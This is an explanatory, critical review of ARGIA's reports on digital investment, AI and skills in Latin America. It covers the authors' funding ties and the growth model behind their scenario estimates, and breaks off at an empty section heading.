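# Ángel Melguizo's ARGIA reports on AI, technology and economic policy

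## ARGIA, its partners and the bodies behind its reports

Ángel Melguizo is a Spanish economist who specialises in economic growth, public policy and the digital economy. He is a founding partner of the consultancy ARGIA Green, Tech & Economics, where he works with Víctor Muñoz, an engineer who served in Colombia's government, and Manuel Balmaseda, a macroeconomist. Since 2023 they have published estimates of what Latin America and the Caribbean could gain from digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI), and of what the region would need to achieve those gains.

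The core of this work is three books from Fundación Carolina, a Spanish public-private foundation for cooperation with Latin America. The alliance report, *Digitales, verdes y aliados* (Aguilar, Melguizo and colleagues, November 2023), estimated how much European digital investment would add to the region's growth. The skills report, *Habilidades para la economía digital* (Muñoz, Balmaseda and Melguizo, July 2025), covers the training of workers. The sustainability report, *Sostenibilidad 4.0* (Fundación Carolina, 2026), treats electricity as a condition for growth from AI. Balmaseda, Melguizo and Muñoz (2026) call the three books a trilogy in *Infraestructuras digitales y sostenibilidad 4.0*, a set of slides for a summer course in Santander.

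### The partners

Melguizo headed the Latin America unit of the OECD Development Centre and was a lead specialist at the Inter-American Development Bank. He was also a principal economist at the Spanish bank BBVA and an adviser in the economic office of Spain's prime minister. He was vice president for external and regulatory affairs at AT&T Latin America, where, according to the biography attached to CAF's *EU and Latin America's great digital opportunity* (2023), he was responsible for the company's position on telecoms and digital rules. He advised the European Union's foreign policy chief on digital diplomacy, according to *Angel Melguizo*, his speaker page for the trade fair MWC Barcelona. M360's *Ángel Melguizo* describes him as an external adviser to leading telecoms firms. Both advisory roles are relevant to judging the independence of the alliance report, which assesses an EU programme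 and had a telecoms operator behind it.

His work at the OECD also influenced the argument. In July 2023, in *America Latina y el Caribe. La triple transición*, Melguizo (2023) described the region's difficulties as four "traps": low productivity, social vulnerability, weak institutions and a polluting pattern of growth. The four traps come from the 2019 edition of the *Latin American Economic Outlook*, a publication he had coordinated at the OECD. Aguilar and colleagues devoted a chapter of the alliance report to digital remedies for them.

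Muñoz became Colombia's first chief information officer in 2018 and secretary general of its presidency in 2021, according to the speaker biographies in Fundación Carolina's *Tecnología, ciencia y poder*. He also invests in technology companies. Writing alone, he has focused mainly on AI governance. For example, Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, compares Latin American and international rules.

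Balmaseda was global chief economist of the cement company CEMEX from 2006 to 2022, after eight years in senior economic posts at BBVA. Ana Luisa Aguilar, the alliance report's fourth author, is CEMEX's chief economist for Mexico. The report measures capital with a method from a 2007 paper by Balmaseda and Melguizo, which predates ARGIA, and checks its results against work that Balmaseda published in 1997.

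ARGIA's founding date is not on public record. Fundación Carolina's biographies of August 2026 name all three men as founders or co-founders but give no year. The firm existed by 26 July 2023, when Melguizo spoke in Santander under its name.

### Who asked for the work, and who paid

Outside bodies have backed these works in different ways. A commissioning body requests a study, chooses its subject and usually pays a fee. A sponsor gives money or its name to a programme that includes studies. A data partner supplies information, with or without payment.

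The alliance report has features of both a commission and a sponsorship. It belongs to a research programme that Fundación Carolina runs with the telecoms operator Telefónica, and Telefónica's *Digital, green and allies* presents it as part of that programme. In the foreword, Telefónica's head of global public affairs strategy and the foundation's then director write that their institutions wanted this edition to concentrate on economic relations between Europe and Latin America. The authors thank staff of both bodies for direction and suggestions. The foreword also describes the authors as independent economists, and the foundation states that it does not necessarily share their opinions. The fee, if there was one, is not public. Telefónica had a commercial interest in the subject, since the report's most favourable scenario depends partly on better regulation and the authors call in one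 chapter for rules that encourage investment.

The staffing company Adecco was a data partner for the skills report. Two of its employees worked with ARGIA on a database of supply and demand for 11 skills. They are thanked in the acknowledgements, which don't mention any payment. The sustainability report relies on Clarity AI's database, which covers the emissions, energy and water use of 1,381 companies in Spain, Portugal and Latin America. The terms of the arrangement with Clarity AI are unpublished, which matters because Balmaseda and colleagues also recommend the company's framework as an example of credible certification.

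In 2023 CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, published *Global Gateway en América Latina y el Caribe*, a report on the EU's Global Gateway programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Melguizo, then a consultant to the bank on digital policy, wrote it with Muñoz and Gustavo Beliz, a former Argentine secretary for strategic affairs. That October the three argued in a column for CAF that Europe should enlarge the programme, using credit instruments that CAF and other development banks offer. CAF stood to gain from this advice, though it may well be right.

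Melguizo signed some other works, which are not ARGIA studies, under different affiliations. One of them, *Conectando regiones, cerrando brechas, construyendo soberanía* (Torreblanca, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), contains the clearest funding disclosure. It acknowledges support from Spain's foreign ministry through a yearly programme for think tanks that study the country's foreign policy priorities, and it lists Melguizo and Muñoz as visiting fellows of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. Lebdioui and Melguizo (2025) argued in a paper for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that designs borrowed from nature could make AI use less energy. Melguizo signed it as a member of the TIDE Centre, an Oxford research centre on technology and industrial development.

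| Year | Work | Authors | Publisher | Affiliation | Funder or data partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Global Gateway en América Latina y el Caribe* | Beliz, Melguizo, Muñoz | CAF | Melguizo: consultant to CAF | CAF; fee not public |
| 2023 | Alliance report | Aguilar, Melguizo, Balmaseda, Muñoz | Fundación Carolina | ARGIA; Aguilar at CEMEX | Joint programme with Telefónica; fee not public |
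| 2025 | *Conectando regiones* | Torreblanca, Sánchez, Acevedo, Melguizo, Muñoz | Fundación Carolina and ECFR | ECFR | Spain's foreign ministry |
| 2025 | Skills report | Muñoz, Balmaseda, Melguizo | Fundación Carolina | ARGIA | Data: Adecco; payment not public |
| 2025 | Paper on AI, biodiversity and energy | Lebdioui, Melguizo | UNDP | TIDE Centre, Oxford | Not known |
| 2025 | *Financiando el futuro*, a proposal for digital development bonds | Balmaseda, Melguizo, Muñoz | *Pensamiento Iberoamericano* | ARGIA's three partners | Not known |
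| 2026 | *El código verde*, a book on AI and energy | Melguizo, Muñoz | Not known | Two ARGIA partners | Not known |
| 2026 | Sustainability report | Melguizo, Balmaseda, Muñoz | Fundación Carolina | ARGIA | Data: Clarity AI; payment not public |

No other ARGIA commission appears to be public, on Spain alone or on any other subject. Muñoz's publication list also includes books, commentary and the paper on AI and biodiversity.

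These publications come from a small group of people. The ECFR paper's interviewees include Renata Dutra and Ignacio Corlazzoli. Both are also thanked in the alliance report, Dutra as one of its contacts at Telefónica and Corlazzoli in connection with the CAF project. So when two of these publications recommend the same thing, the second is weak confirmation of the first.

### The shared model

All three Fundación Carolina books use what Aguilar and colleagues call the ARGIA GT&E model. At its heart is a production function, an equation that gives an economy's output from its capital, its labour and its productivity. The standard version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

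Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output (GDP), K is the stock of capital such as machines, buildings and networks, and L is labour. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.4, 1% more capital yields about 0.4% more output. A is total factor productivity, which covers better technology and management and anything else that lets the same machines and workers produce more.

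For growth rates the equation turns into a sum:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1−α) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

An invented economy grows by 2.5% in a year. Its capital grows by 2%, its labour by 1.5%, and α is 0.4. Capital then contributes 0.8 points (0.4 × 2) and labour 0.9 points (0.6 × 1.5). The economist assigns the remaining 0.8 points to productivity.

That last figure is calculated as a remainder, not measured directly, so it changes whenever another number does. Aguilar and colleagues set α separately for each country, at 0.65 for Mexico and between 0.40 and 0.45 for Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Chile. Using Mexico's value for the same invented economy would attribute 1.3 points of growth to capital, about 0.5 to labour and only 0.7 to productivity.

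ARGIA's own contribution is to break down the remainder. The alliance report separates technological capital, the stock of digital equipment and technology, from other physical capital, and skilled workers from unskilled ones. Technological capital forms part of K and also raises A, because a new technique in one industry can spread to others. The skills report further divides skilled workers into those with "soft" abilities such as negotiation and those with technical ones such as programming. In the sustainability report, technological capital produces less than it could when electricity runs short. Economists widely accept that technology spills over from one firm to the next, but the size of the effect in Honduras or Peru is much harder to know, and the model's estimated gains from digital investment depend on it.

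### Baselines and scenarios

ARGIA estimates what a policy would add by comparing it with a baseline scenario without the policy. It takes the baseline's growth rate from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so the baseline will be too high if the IMF overestimates the region's growth. The alliance report uses IMF projections that average 2.16% a year for 2024 to 2027, and the skills report uses 2.5% a year for 2026 to 2030. Baseline productivity is again a remainder, the part of the IMF's projected growth that projected capital and labour do not explain.

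An alternative scenario changes one or more inputs and repeats the calculation. If the invented economy has an output of 100 and a capital stock of 300, of which 5% wears out each year, then 15 of investment is needed to replace what wears out. Investment of 21 therefore adds 6 to the stock, which is the 2% growth assumed above. If a foreign programme brings in another 3 of investment, the stock grows by 3% instead, capital contributes 1.2 percentage points to growth rather than 0.8, and output grows by 2.9%.

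Extra investment worth 3% of output has added 0.4 points to growth. That is a modest return for one year, though the new capital will keep producing in later years. The productivity channel matters so much to ARGIA's results because the same investment yields more if it raises productivity (A) as well as capital (K). The 0.4 points are also a gross figure, since someone has to finance the investment and may expect repayment with interest.

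The 2.9% result depends on the extra investment and the value of α, and the arithmetic does not show whether that investment will arrive. If half of it does, the gain is 0.2 points. If the foreign money merely replaces projects that local firms would have paid for anyway, there may be no gain. A forecast, by contrast, is a judgement about what will probably happen, so its author has to weigh such possibilities. Slow growth in later years would count against a forecast, but it would not refute a scenario whose condition was never met. Scenarios are therefore hard to prove wrong, and their value depends on how plausible their assumptions are.

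Those assumptions are demanding. In the alliance report's best case, growth is 0.84 points a year above the baseline, and according to the foreword, the gains depend on quick allocation of funds and sound regulation. The skills report's scenarios assume that training closes the gaps they target by 2030. In the Green AI Valley, the sustainability report's most ambitious scenario, Latin America captures a quarter of world electricity demand for advanced computing. Readers also can't add the gains from the three books together, because their baselines and periods differ and the same technological capital drives growth in each.

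## 2023 to 2025: European investment in Latin America's digital economy

The European Union set up Global Gateway in 2021 to finance infrastructure abroad, and aims to mobilise up to €300 billion worldwide by 2027. In March 2023 the EU and Latin America and the Caribbean launched the EU-LAC Digital Alliance, a framework for talks on digital rules and for joint projects such as BELLA, a cable programme that links research networks on both sides of the Atlantic. At a summit in Brussels that July with CELAC, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the EU's institutions and member states committed more than €45 billion to the region up to 2027. Melguizo and his co-authors welcomed both Global Gateway and the Digital Alliance, but have complained mainly that Europe put too little money into them.

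### CAF's report and its proposed platform

In a 2023 report for CAF, Beliz, Melguizo and Muñoz propose joint work in four areas: internet access and security, digital industry, public services and skills, and what they call global financial diplomacy. The last combines European money and private investment with shared rules on data, AI and the taxation of digital services.

The authors argue that expanding internet access will take more than building networks. Only about 3% of the region's people live where there is no mobile broadband, but 35% do not use it. One gigabyte of data costs 2.7% of an average family's monthly income, above the 2% that the International Telecommunication Union considers affordable. The authors therefore want Europe to support training and cheaper access as well as 5G, fibre and satellites. They also ask it to back national AI strategies that include ethical and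 environmental criteria, and offer Spain's programme for energy-saving algorithms as a model.

Their most concrete institutional idea is a "Platform 360" for digital development, run by CAF. It would hold policy talks with governments, companies and charities, share a working space with the European Investment Bank, and assemble experts to turn the projects announced in Brussels into loans and investments. CAF's country offices would help design projects from the start. CAF counts about 20 of the more than 130 projects on the Brussels list as specifically digital, so there was a case for a body that could develop more of them. The platform would also make CAF a permanent intermediary between European funds and Latin American governments.

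### Data and baseline of the alliance report

The alliance report, published that November, tried to calculate what the European money would achieve. Aguilar and colleagues built a database covering 1995 to 2022 for 16 economies that produce 95% of the region's GDP. Data on output and physical capital come from the Penn World Table, an academic database, up to 2019 and from the IMF after that. Worker numbers come from the International Labour Organization, and workers count as skilled if they have completed some form of higher education.

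Technological capital is harder to measure. The authors approximate it with spending on research and development (R&D), using UNESCO figures. For Jamaica and the Dominican Republic they had no such figures and extrapolated from similar countries. In the model's equation for productivity, human capital and the share of skilled workers stand beside technological capital:

A = a(technological capital, human capital, skilled workers ÷ all workers)

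The weakness is that the scenarios add spending on 5G, cables and other digital projects to a stock measured as research. Research often spreads from one firm to another, but the benefits of a cable may not spread in the same way.

Between 1995 and 2022 the region grew by 2.41% a year. Physical capital contributed 1.06 percentage points, labour 0.99, technological capital 0.21 and productivity only 0.14. The baseline for 2024 to 2027 has slower growth, at 2.16% a year, but productivity contributes 0.73 points. According to the paper, productivity has not contributed anything close to that outside the commodity boom of 2004 to 2013. If productivity growth is weak again, the region will grow more slowly in every scenario, though the gap between each scenario and the baseline may not change much.

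### Three scenarios for 2024 to 2027

| Scenario | Total investment (billion dollars) | Share for technology | New skilled jobs | Annual growth | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none added | n/a | none added | 2.16% | n/a |
| "Only Europe" | 45 | 20% | 0.4 million | 2.25% | 0.09 |
| "Complementary Financing" | 135 | 20% | 1.2 million | 2.43% | 0.27 |
| "More Digital Alliance" | 180 | 40% | 10 million | 3.00% | 0.84 |

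The first scenario uses only the money Europe had announced. Aguilar and colleagues spread it evenly over four years, treat one euro as one dollar and ignore inflation. They also assume that all of it is new, though they acknowledge that this is debated. If it is not, even the estimated gain of 0.09 points is too high.

That gain is small because the programme is small relative to the region's economies. Its physical investment of €9 billion a year equals about 0.5% of what the region invested in 2022, and growth depends on a stock of capital that took decades to build. The €2.25 billion a year for technology matters more because it equals about 4% of the region's spending on research and innovation. This technology funding accounts for most of the 0.05 points of the gain that come from higher productivity. The other 0.04 points come from the larger stock of capital.

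In the second scenario, private investors and public bodies add 90 billion dollars, two for every European dollar, and the gain triples to 0.27 points. The estimated extra output over the four years is almost 99 billion dollars. This is less than the 135 billion invested, but the new capital would continue to produce output after 2027.

The claim that growth could rise by almost one percentage point a year comes from the third scenario, which combines 45 billion dollars from Europe, 90 billion from private investors and 45 billion from governments and development banks. Physical investment is 108 billion dollars in both the second scenario (80% of 135 billion) and the third (60% of 180 billion). The increase in the growth gain from 0.27 to 0.84 points therefore comes entirely from an extra 45 billion dollars for technology and 8.8 million more skilled workers.

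A rough calculation can separate the effects of technology and training. In the first scenario, technology spillovers add 0.04 points and training adds about 0.01. The third scenario has eight times the technology money and 25 times the skilled jobs, so scaling up in proportion gives 0.32 points from technology and 0.25 from training. These add up to the reported 0.57 points of extra productivity. The remaining 0.27 points come from more capital.

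By this calculation, investment yields about 0.6 of the 0.84 points. About 0.3 points depend on private investors, who supply half the money, and about 0.15 on Europe's own contribution. These shares are approximate because rounding makes the 0.01 for training uncertain, but they show that little of the best case depends on money anyone had promised.

The ARGIA model can include better regulation as a separate factor, but this exercise treats it as the condition for private investment to arrive and does not estimate its effect separately. The 0.84 points therefore cannot show the effect of a particular reform, or whether reform would attract 90 billion dollars rather than 20 billion.

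The training assumption is at least as demanding. Ten million extra skilled workers would raise their share of employment from 25% in the baseline to 28% by 2027. Under the definition used in the data, each would need a higher-education qualification, so a short programming course would not count. The full 180 billion dollars goes to physical capital and technology, leaving no separate budget for teaching these workers. But the authors assume that training creates no additional employment, which keeps their estimate lower than it might have been.

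### Results by country

The EU had not published a breakdown by country, so the authors had to guess how much money each country would receive. They divided both the investment and the skilled jobs among the countries according to GDP.

| Country | Baseline growth | "Only Europe" | "Complementary Financing" | "More Digital Alliance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.84% | 1.89% | 1.99% | 2.35% |
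| Mexico | 1.76% | 1.93% | 2.26% | 3.32% |
| Argentina | 1.98% | 2.09% | 2.31% | 3.04% |
| Colombia | 2.84% | 2.97% | 3.22% | 3.86% |
| Chile | 2.14% | 2.30% | 2.61% | 3.53% |
| Peru | 2.96% | 3.24% | 3.75% | 4.93% |
| Honduras | 3.72% | 4.38% | 5.45% | 7.42% |
| Jamaica | 1.71% | 2.49% | 3.71% | 5.83% |
| Guatemala | 3.58% | 4.44% | 5.75% | 8.32% |
| Dominican Republic | 4.86% | 5.56% | 6.67% | 8.93% |

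The largest gains go to countries that now invest least in research. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to need, since a little more infrastructure or training makes a large difference where infrastructure and skills are scarce. That is reasonable up to a point, but they exaggerate the effect by dividing the money according to GDP. Guatemala produces 1.7% of the region's GDP and does 0.2% of its research, so the percentage increase in its technology spending is about eight times the region's. Brazil gains least because it does two thirds of the region's research with about a third of the region's GDP.

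The model then applies the same response to technological capital in every country, because the authors found no estimates for individual countries. In the results, Guatemala grows by 8.3% a year, although none of the 16 economies averaged 5% between 1995 and 2022. Two of the four countries that gain most, Jamaica and the Dominican Republic, are also the countries without their own research data.

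The country results do not add up to the regional one either. Weighted by GDP, the countries' baseline rates average about 2.1%, close to the regional figure, but their gains in the third scenario average about 1.2 points, well above the 0.84 in the regional simulation. The alliance report also concludes that Europe's money alone would not help Honduras, Guatemala or Jamaica catch up with the rest of the region, yet the country results give those three between 0.66 and 0.86 extra points a year and Brazil 0.05. The regional estimate is safer to use, and the country figures are best read as a rough ranking.

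### Regulation, AI and Telefónica's interest

Section 2.5 of the alliance report describes Latin America's move towards European rules on personal data. Most of the region's constitutions protected a right to control one's own data, and newer laws followed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but more than 40% of countries still had no such law. Several countries had adopted ethical frameworks for AI, and the region's UNESCO members had endorsed the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The report favours regional cooperation and a Latin American approach over simply copying EU rules.

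AI plays a limited part in the economic argument. Aguilar and colleagues extrapolate from a study that the consultancy AlphaBeta prepared for Google, and estimate that a rapid digital push could make the region's GDP 26% higher in 2030. They also cite an estimate by McKinsey, another consultancy, that generative AI could increase the impact of new technologies by at least half. The simulation uses neither figure and has no separate input for AI.

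The same section recommends equal rules for companies that offer equal services, and rules that encourage investment. As evidence, it reports that telecoms investment is over 60% higher in countries with modern regulation, credible institutions and incentives to compete and invest. Melguizo and a co-author wrote one of the two studies behind that figure. A comparison like this doesn't show how much of the difference is due to regulation, since countries with credible institutions tend to attract more investment of every sort.

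Telefónica, which sponsored the research programme, would benefit directly from the "fair share" contribution, under which large generators of internet traffic would negotiate payments to the operators that carry it. The authors single out this proposal from the ideas that European telecoms operators were promoting, and refer readers to two studies of its effects, one of which is hosted on Telefónica's website. They don't discuss objections to it, such as that customers already pay operators for access and could pay again through higher prices for online services. This doesn't make the growth estimates wrong, but it is a reason to seek a second opinion on what "adequate" regulation involves.

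### The proposals of 2025

Two years later, Melguizo and Muñoz returned to the subject with colleagues from the think tank ECFR. Torreblanca, Sánchez and colleagues, in *Connecting regions, closing gaps, building sovereignty*, addressed the governments that were to meet at the next EU-CELAC summit, in Colombia in November 2025. They make seven recommendations on AI:

1. Data protection authorities in the two regions should hold regular talks.
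2. More Latin American countries should seek recognition that their privacy laws match the GDPR, which allows data to flow freely. Argentina and Uruguay already had it.
3. Both regions should discuss new rights together, such as the protection of brain data, on which Chile and Colombia are ahead of Europe.
4. They should create a shared Euro-Latin American data space.
5. Companies from both should take part in InvestAI, the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including very large computing centres.
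6. Europe should help governments to write AI strategies that cover institutions, trial regulation and training.
7. The two should build a regional market for AI in industries where they are strong, such as energy, finance, mobility and health.

The paper also advises Latin American governments to strengthen their institutions, infrastructure, oversight and basic digital skills before introducing comprehensive AI laws. This is sensible where a regulator lacks the staff to enforce a long statute, though it could leave people without protection while companies and ministries adopt AI quickly. The paper does not specify which safeguards should come first.

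The paper is harsher on Global Gateway than the alliance report is. Torreblanca and colleagues call Global Gateway's projects and budgets "extremely modest", describe poor coordination among EU departments, and find a "limited carry-over effect on private investment". The last finding is directly relevant to the alliance report's best case, which needs two private dollars for every European one. The paper shares two authors with the alliance report and appeared more than a year into the four-year period that the best case covers.

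The projects listed in the 2025 paper are also far from the scale of the third scenario, which assumes $18 billion a year for technology. They include an extension of BELLA, two centres for satellite data in Chile and Panama, and €10 million from the EU and Spain for satellite internet in the Caribbean. To speed things up, the authors asked the Colombian summit for a permanent coordinating body under CELAC, more staff for EU delegations and trade agreements on digital services. A summit declaration could endorse all three, but carrying them out would require later budgets, appointments and negotiations.

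Balmaseda, Melguizo and Muñoz propose digital development bonds in *Financiando el futuro*, the other 2025 proposal. Investors would lend money for digital projects, and the issuer would repay them on a fixed date. Networks and data centres earn their income over many years, so an issuer whose bonds fell due early would have to borrow again before the projects had paid for themselves. If a development bank guaranteed the bonds, investors would accept lower interest, but the bank and the governments that own it would take the loss if a project failed.

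The alliance report's third scenario includes 22.5 billion dollars a year of private money. Raising all of it through digital bonds would require annual sales larger than those of Latin America's green, social and sustainability bonds combined. According to CAF, those bonds made up a third of the region's bond issues by 2023, at 18 billion dollars a year.

### Reception

Press attention is weak evidence of these works' quality. For example, The Diplomat in Spain's *The EU and Latin America-Caribbean in the new international context* announced the launch of the 2025 paper at Casa de América in Madrid, listing the speakers and themes without assessing the paper. The panel was close to the project. It included the director of Fundación Carolina, Telefónica's Renata Dutra and Antón Leis of Spain's development agency, whom the authors had also interviewed. The foreword to the alliance report praises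 the authors' analytical precision, but it comes from the report's sponsor and publisher and is no more independent than the panel.

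## 2025: the economic value of digital and AI skills

The alliance report's best case depended on training millions of workers, and training is the main subject of the skills report. In it, Muñoz and colleagues estimated how much faster 16 economies in the region would grow between 2026 and 2030 if their workers had the skills employers want.

### Four groups of workers

The authors list 11 skills, drawing mainly on OECD work. Three are technical: programming, data analysis and computer security. Six are "soft": critical thinking, creative thinking, communication, teamwork, negotiation and presentation. The other two, digital literacy and the use of digital tools, are general digital skills.

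Workers fall into four groups according to their education:

- **Basic:** primary or lower secondary school.
- **Intermediate:** upper secondary school, or a course after it that is not higher education.
- **Advanced:** higher education in a subject outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).
- **Expert:** higher education in a STEM subject.

However, Muñoz and colleagues switch from degrees to skills when they count the advanced and expert groups. They classify graduates with technical skills as experts (41% of all graduates) and those with soft skills as advanced (59%), so a linguist who can program may count as an expert.

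This switch matters most when intermediate workers become advanced. In the model, they do so by taking courses in soft skills, and they then raise productivity as much as graduates do. But a course in negotiation doesn't teach a school leaver everything that a degree would. The alliance report used a stricter definition, counting only graduates as skilled.

### How Adecco's data produced the shortages

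ARGIA and Adecco compared the skills workers offered with those employers wanted between 2023 and 2025. They used O*NET, a US database of more than 1,000 occupations. Employers most wanted communication, negotiation, teamwork and programming, while creative thinking was in surplus.

Muñoz and colleagues averaged the differences between supply and demand, separately for soft and technical skills, and scaled them up to the whole workforce. Adecco's records probably cover people looking for work or changing jobs, so the researchers adjusted the result by assuming that a third of workers change jobs each year. They estimated a shortage of 35.4 million workers with soft skills and 4.8 million with technical skills.

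Researchers usually estimate skills gaps by asking firms what their own workers lack, according to a presentation published by CEPAL, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. ARGIA's method relies less on managers' opinions but heavily on the turnover rate. If the adjustment is a simple multiplication, a rate of a quarter instead of a third would reduce the soft-skills shortage to about 27 million. The method also extrapolates from Adecco's candidates to 295 million workers, many of them in informal jobs that a staffing company seldom fills.

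The text refers to data from six countries but twice lists seven. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Mexico appear in both lists, with Colombia as the seventh in one and Uruguay in the other. Colombia is more likely to be correct, because Muñoz and colleagues use its figures to estimate Peru's. Estimates for countries without data are based on countries at a similar level of digital development, so those for Bolivia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua all rely on Dominican data. This makes the five estimates weak but hardly affects the regional total, because Brazil (almost 16 million) and Mexico (14.3 million) have data of their own and account for about 85% of the soft-skills shortage.

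Another error concerns the present workforce. The text divides 64.7 million graduates into 35.4 million advanced workers and 24.8 million experts, which adds up to only 60.2 million. Since 35.4 million is also the size of the soft-skills shortage, somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. The shares of 59% and 41% give about 38 million and 26.5 million, close to the numbers in the simulations:

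| Group (millions of workers) | 2024 | 2030, baseline | 2030, both gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 115 | 109 | 109 |
| Intermediate | 115 | 141 | 106 |
| Advanced | 38 | 47 | 78 |
| Expert | 26 | 32 | 37 |

The number of advanced workers would have to double in six years. A quarter of the people who would otherwise be intermediate workers in 2030 would need to become advanced workers.

Adecco sells recruitment and training, and both businesses benefit from a large skills shortage. There is no sign that this affected the figures. But Muñoz and colleagues publish only summary results from the database, so other economists can't recalculate the shortages.

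### The productivity equation

In the skills report's version of the ARGIA model, productivity rises with technological capital and with the numbers of advanced workers and experts. Advanced workers and experts can partly replace each other, but technology cannot fully replace either. The model also includes an ideal ratio between the two groups, and productivity falls if there are too many or too few experts relative to that ratio. Another parameter determines how much it falls.

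The idea behind the penalty is sensible, because a company may fail to use a good system its engineers have built if nobody reorganises the work or trains the staff. Muñoz and colleagues put the ideal ratio at 2.1 advanced workers for each expert, compared with about 1.5 in the baseline. They give no values for the parameters that determine how much each group adds or how severe the penalty is.

### Results for 2026 to 2030

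Physical capital adds 0.64 percentage points to annual growth in every scenario, and total employment adds 0.99. The remaining columns show what changes, in percentage points a year:

| Scenario | Technological capital | Advanced workers | Experts | Balance between the groups | Unexplained | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 2.50% |
| Expert gap closed | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.61 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 2.59% |
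| Advanced gap closed | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 2.91% |
| Both gaps closed | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 3.31% |
| Both gaps closed, plus technology | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 3.57% |

With both gaps closed, the components add up to 3.30%, which differs from the reported 3.31% only because of rounding. Compared with the baseline, advanced workers add 0.41 points, experts add 0.28 and the better balance adds 0.13. The whole gain comes from higher productivity among the same number of people using the same machines.

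Closing only the expert gap achieves little because the 4.8 million new experts all come from the advanced group. Experts contribute 0.28 points more, but the smaller advanced group contributes 0.08 less and the worse balance subtracts another 0.10.

The last scenario adds 90 billion dollars of technology investment by 2030, partly funded by digital development bonds. That is 18 billion dollars a year over five years, the same rate as in the alliance report's best case. This investment raises growth by another 0.26 points.

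Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this estimate may be a lower limit, since better technology could also make experts more productive. That is possible, but the estimate assumes that every trained worker finds a job that uses the new skills.

### The ideal ratio

Closing the two gaps separately adds 0.41 and 0.09 points, or 0.50 in total, but closing them at the same time adds 0.81. The authors conclude that training must be balanced. However, 0.27 of the extra 0.31 points comes from the balance term, and this result is partly guaranteed because they define the ideal ratio as the one that would exist if employers' demand for both groups were met. Closing both gaps therefore reaches the ideal whatever numbers the Adecco data contain, while closing only one generally misses it.

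This objection doesn't affect most of the total gain. Without the balance term, closing both gaps would still raise growth to about 3.2%. But the simulations can't show that unbalanced training is harmful, because that is one of the model's assumptions.

One of the penalties is also hard to explain. Closing only the advanced gap would leave about 2.6 advanced workers per expert in 2030, which is closer to the ideal of 2.1 than the baseline's 1.5 is. The balance should therefore improve, yet the model produces a loss of 0.04 points. This might be because the ratio passes the ideal early in the period and then moves away from it, but Muñoz and colleagues attribute the loss only to a departure from the ideal.

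A firmer test would estimate the effects of skills from past growth. *Capital humano, innovación y digitalización* (Tovar-Sánchez, 2025) uses statistical models of this kind to study higher education, specialised workers, digitalisation and growth in Latin America from 2000 to 2019. Such models can also mislead, because richer countries can afford more education, but they can at least be tested against the data.

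### Training costs and recommendations

Muñoz and colleagues want governments to use their estimates in cost-benefit analyses, but they calculate only the benefits. The simulations leave out teachers' pay, working hours lost to training and the possibility that people drop out. At a hypothetical 1,000 dollars a person, training 40.2 million people would cost about 40 billion dollars, and degrees would cost far more.

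Training costs could also change which policy looks best. Closing the advanced gap adds 0.41 points by training 35.4 million people, or about 0.012 points per million. Closing the expert gap adds 0.09 points by training only 4.8 million, or about 0.019 per million. Even after the penalty for imbalance, technical training yields roughly 60% more growth per person trained. Soft-skills training would be the better investment only if it were cheaper per person by enough to offset that difference, and the authors don't examine whether it is.

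It is also uncertain whether training on this scale would work. *Nunca es tarde para invertir en habilidades del siglo XXI*, an article from the Inter-American Development Bank (BID in Spanish), reports very little agreement about which programmes improve adults' soft skills. The bank's researchers called recent studies encouraging and ran a two-year experiment in communication and leadership training at one of the region's largest clothing retailers. Results from one company would be weak evidence for a programme covering 35 million people.

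The skills report ends with ten recommendations. It recommends that governments adopt a common list of skills, map supply and demand with private job platforms, and offer courses of three to six months in general digital skills. It also recommends that schools teach programming and that online platforms offer short certificates in fields such as writing prompts for AI. Its other proposals are a quota of 30% to 40% for women in publicly funded STEM programmes, tax incentives for small companies that train their staff, access to supercomputers such as Barcelona's, a regional council on digital governance, and digital development bonds.

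These recommendations fit the simulations poorly. None is a programme for soft skills, which account for 35.4 million of the 40.2 million people to be trained. General digital skills have their own recommendation, but the growth estimates don't include them. The 109 million workers in the basic group, a third of the workforce in 2030, gain no new skills in any scenario, because Muñoz and colleagues assume they would need formal schooling first. Basic courses may still be worth paying for, since they help people use public services and look for work.

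Two of the organizations behind the study could benefit from its advice. Adecco is an obvious candidate to help map skills, and the study suggests that Fundación Carolina, which published it, could run or coordinate some of the training and mapping.

### AI and jobs

The skills report's third chapter reviews other researchers' estimates of how AI will affect work, which differ widely for Latin America. McKinsey estimated in 2018 that AI could contribute up to 5.4% of the region's GDP by 2030, while the economists Raúl Katz and Juan Jung put the figure at 1.03%. A study for the Inter-American Development Bank found that AI could affect about 84 million of the region's jobs within a year and 114 million by the end of the decade. The first number is equivalent to more than a quarter of the workforce in ARGIA's 16 economies. Both figures are extrapolated from Mexico and measure exposure to AI,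 which may change a job without eliminating it.

Muñoz and colleagues conclude that AI will transform more jobs than it removes. Their evidence for particular occupations is less convincing. On a single page, they list legal services among the fields at high risk of automation and law among the professions resistant to it. Their sources for these two claims are a *Forbes* article and a university's web page.

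The simulations have no input for AI. Employment grows by 34 million in every scenario, so AI destroys no jobs on balance, and the demand for skills in 2030 follows the pattern that Adecco observed between 2023 and 2025. But the chapter also cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 39% of current skills will change or become obsolete by 2030. Employers may need fewer than 4.8 million additional experts if AI takes over more programming, or more if companies need extra people to build and supervise AI systems. The growth figures therefore estimate the value of a better-trained workforce in general and provide little information about AI skills in particular.

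### Independent evidence from 2025 and 2026

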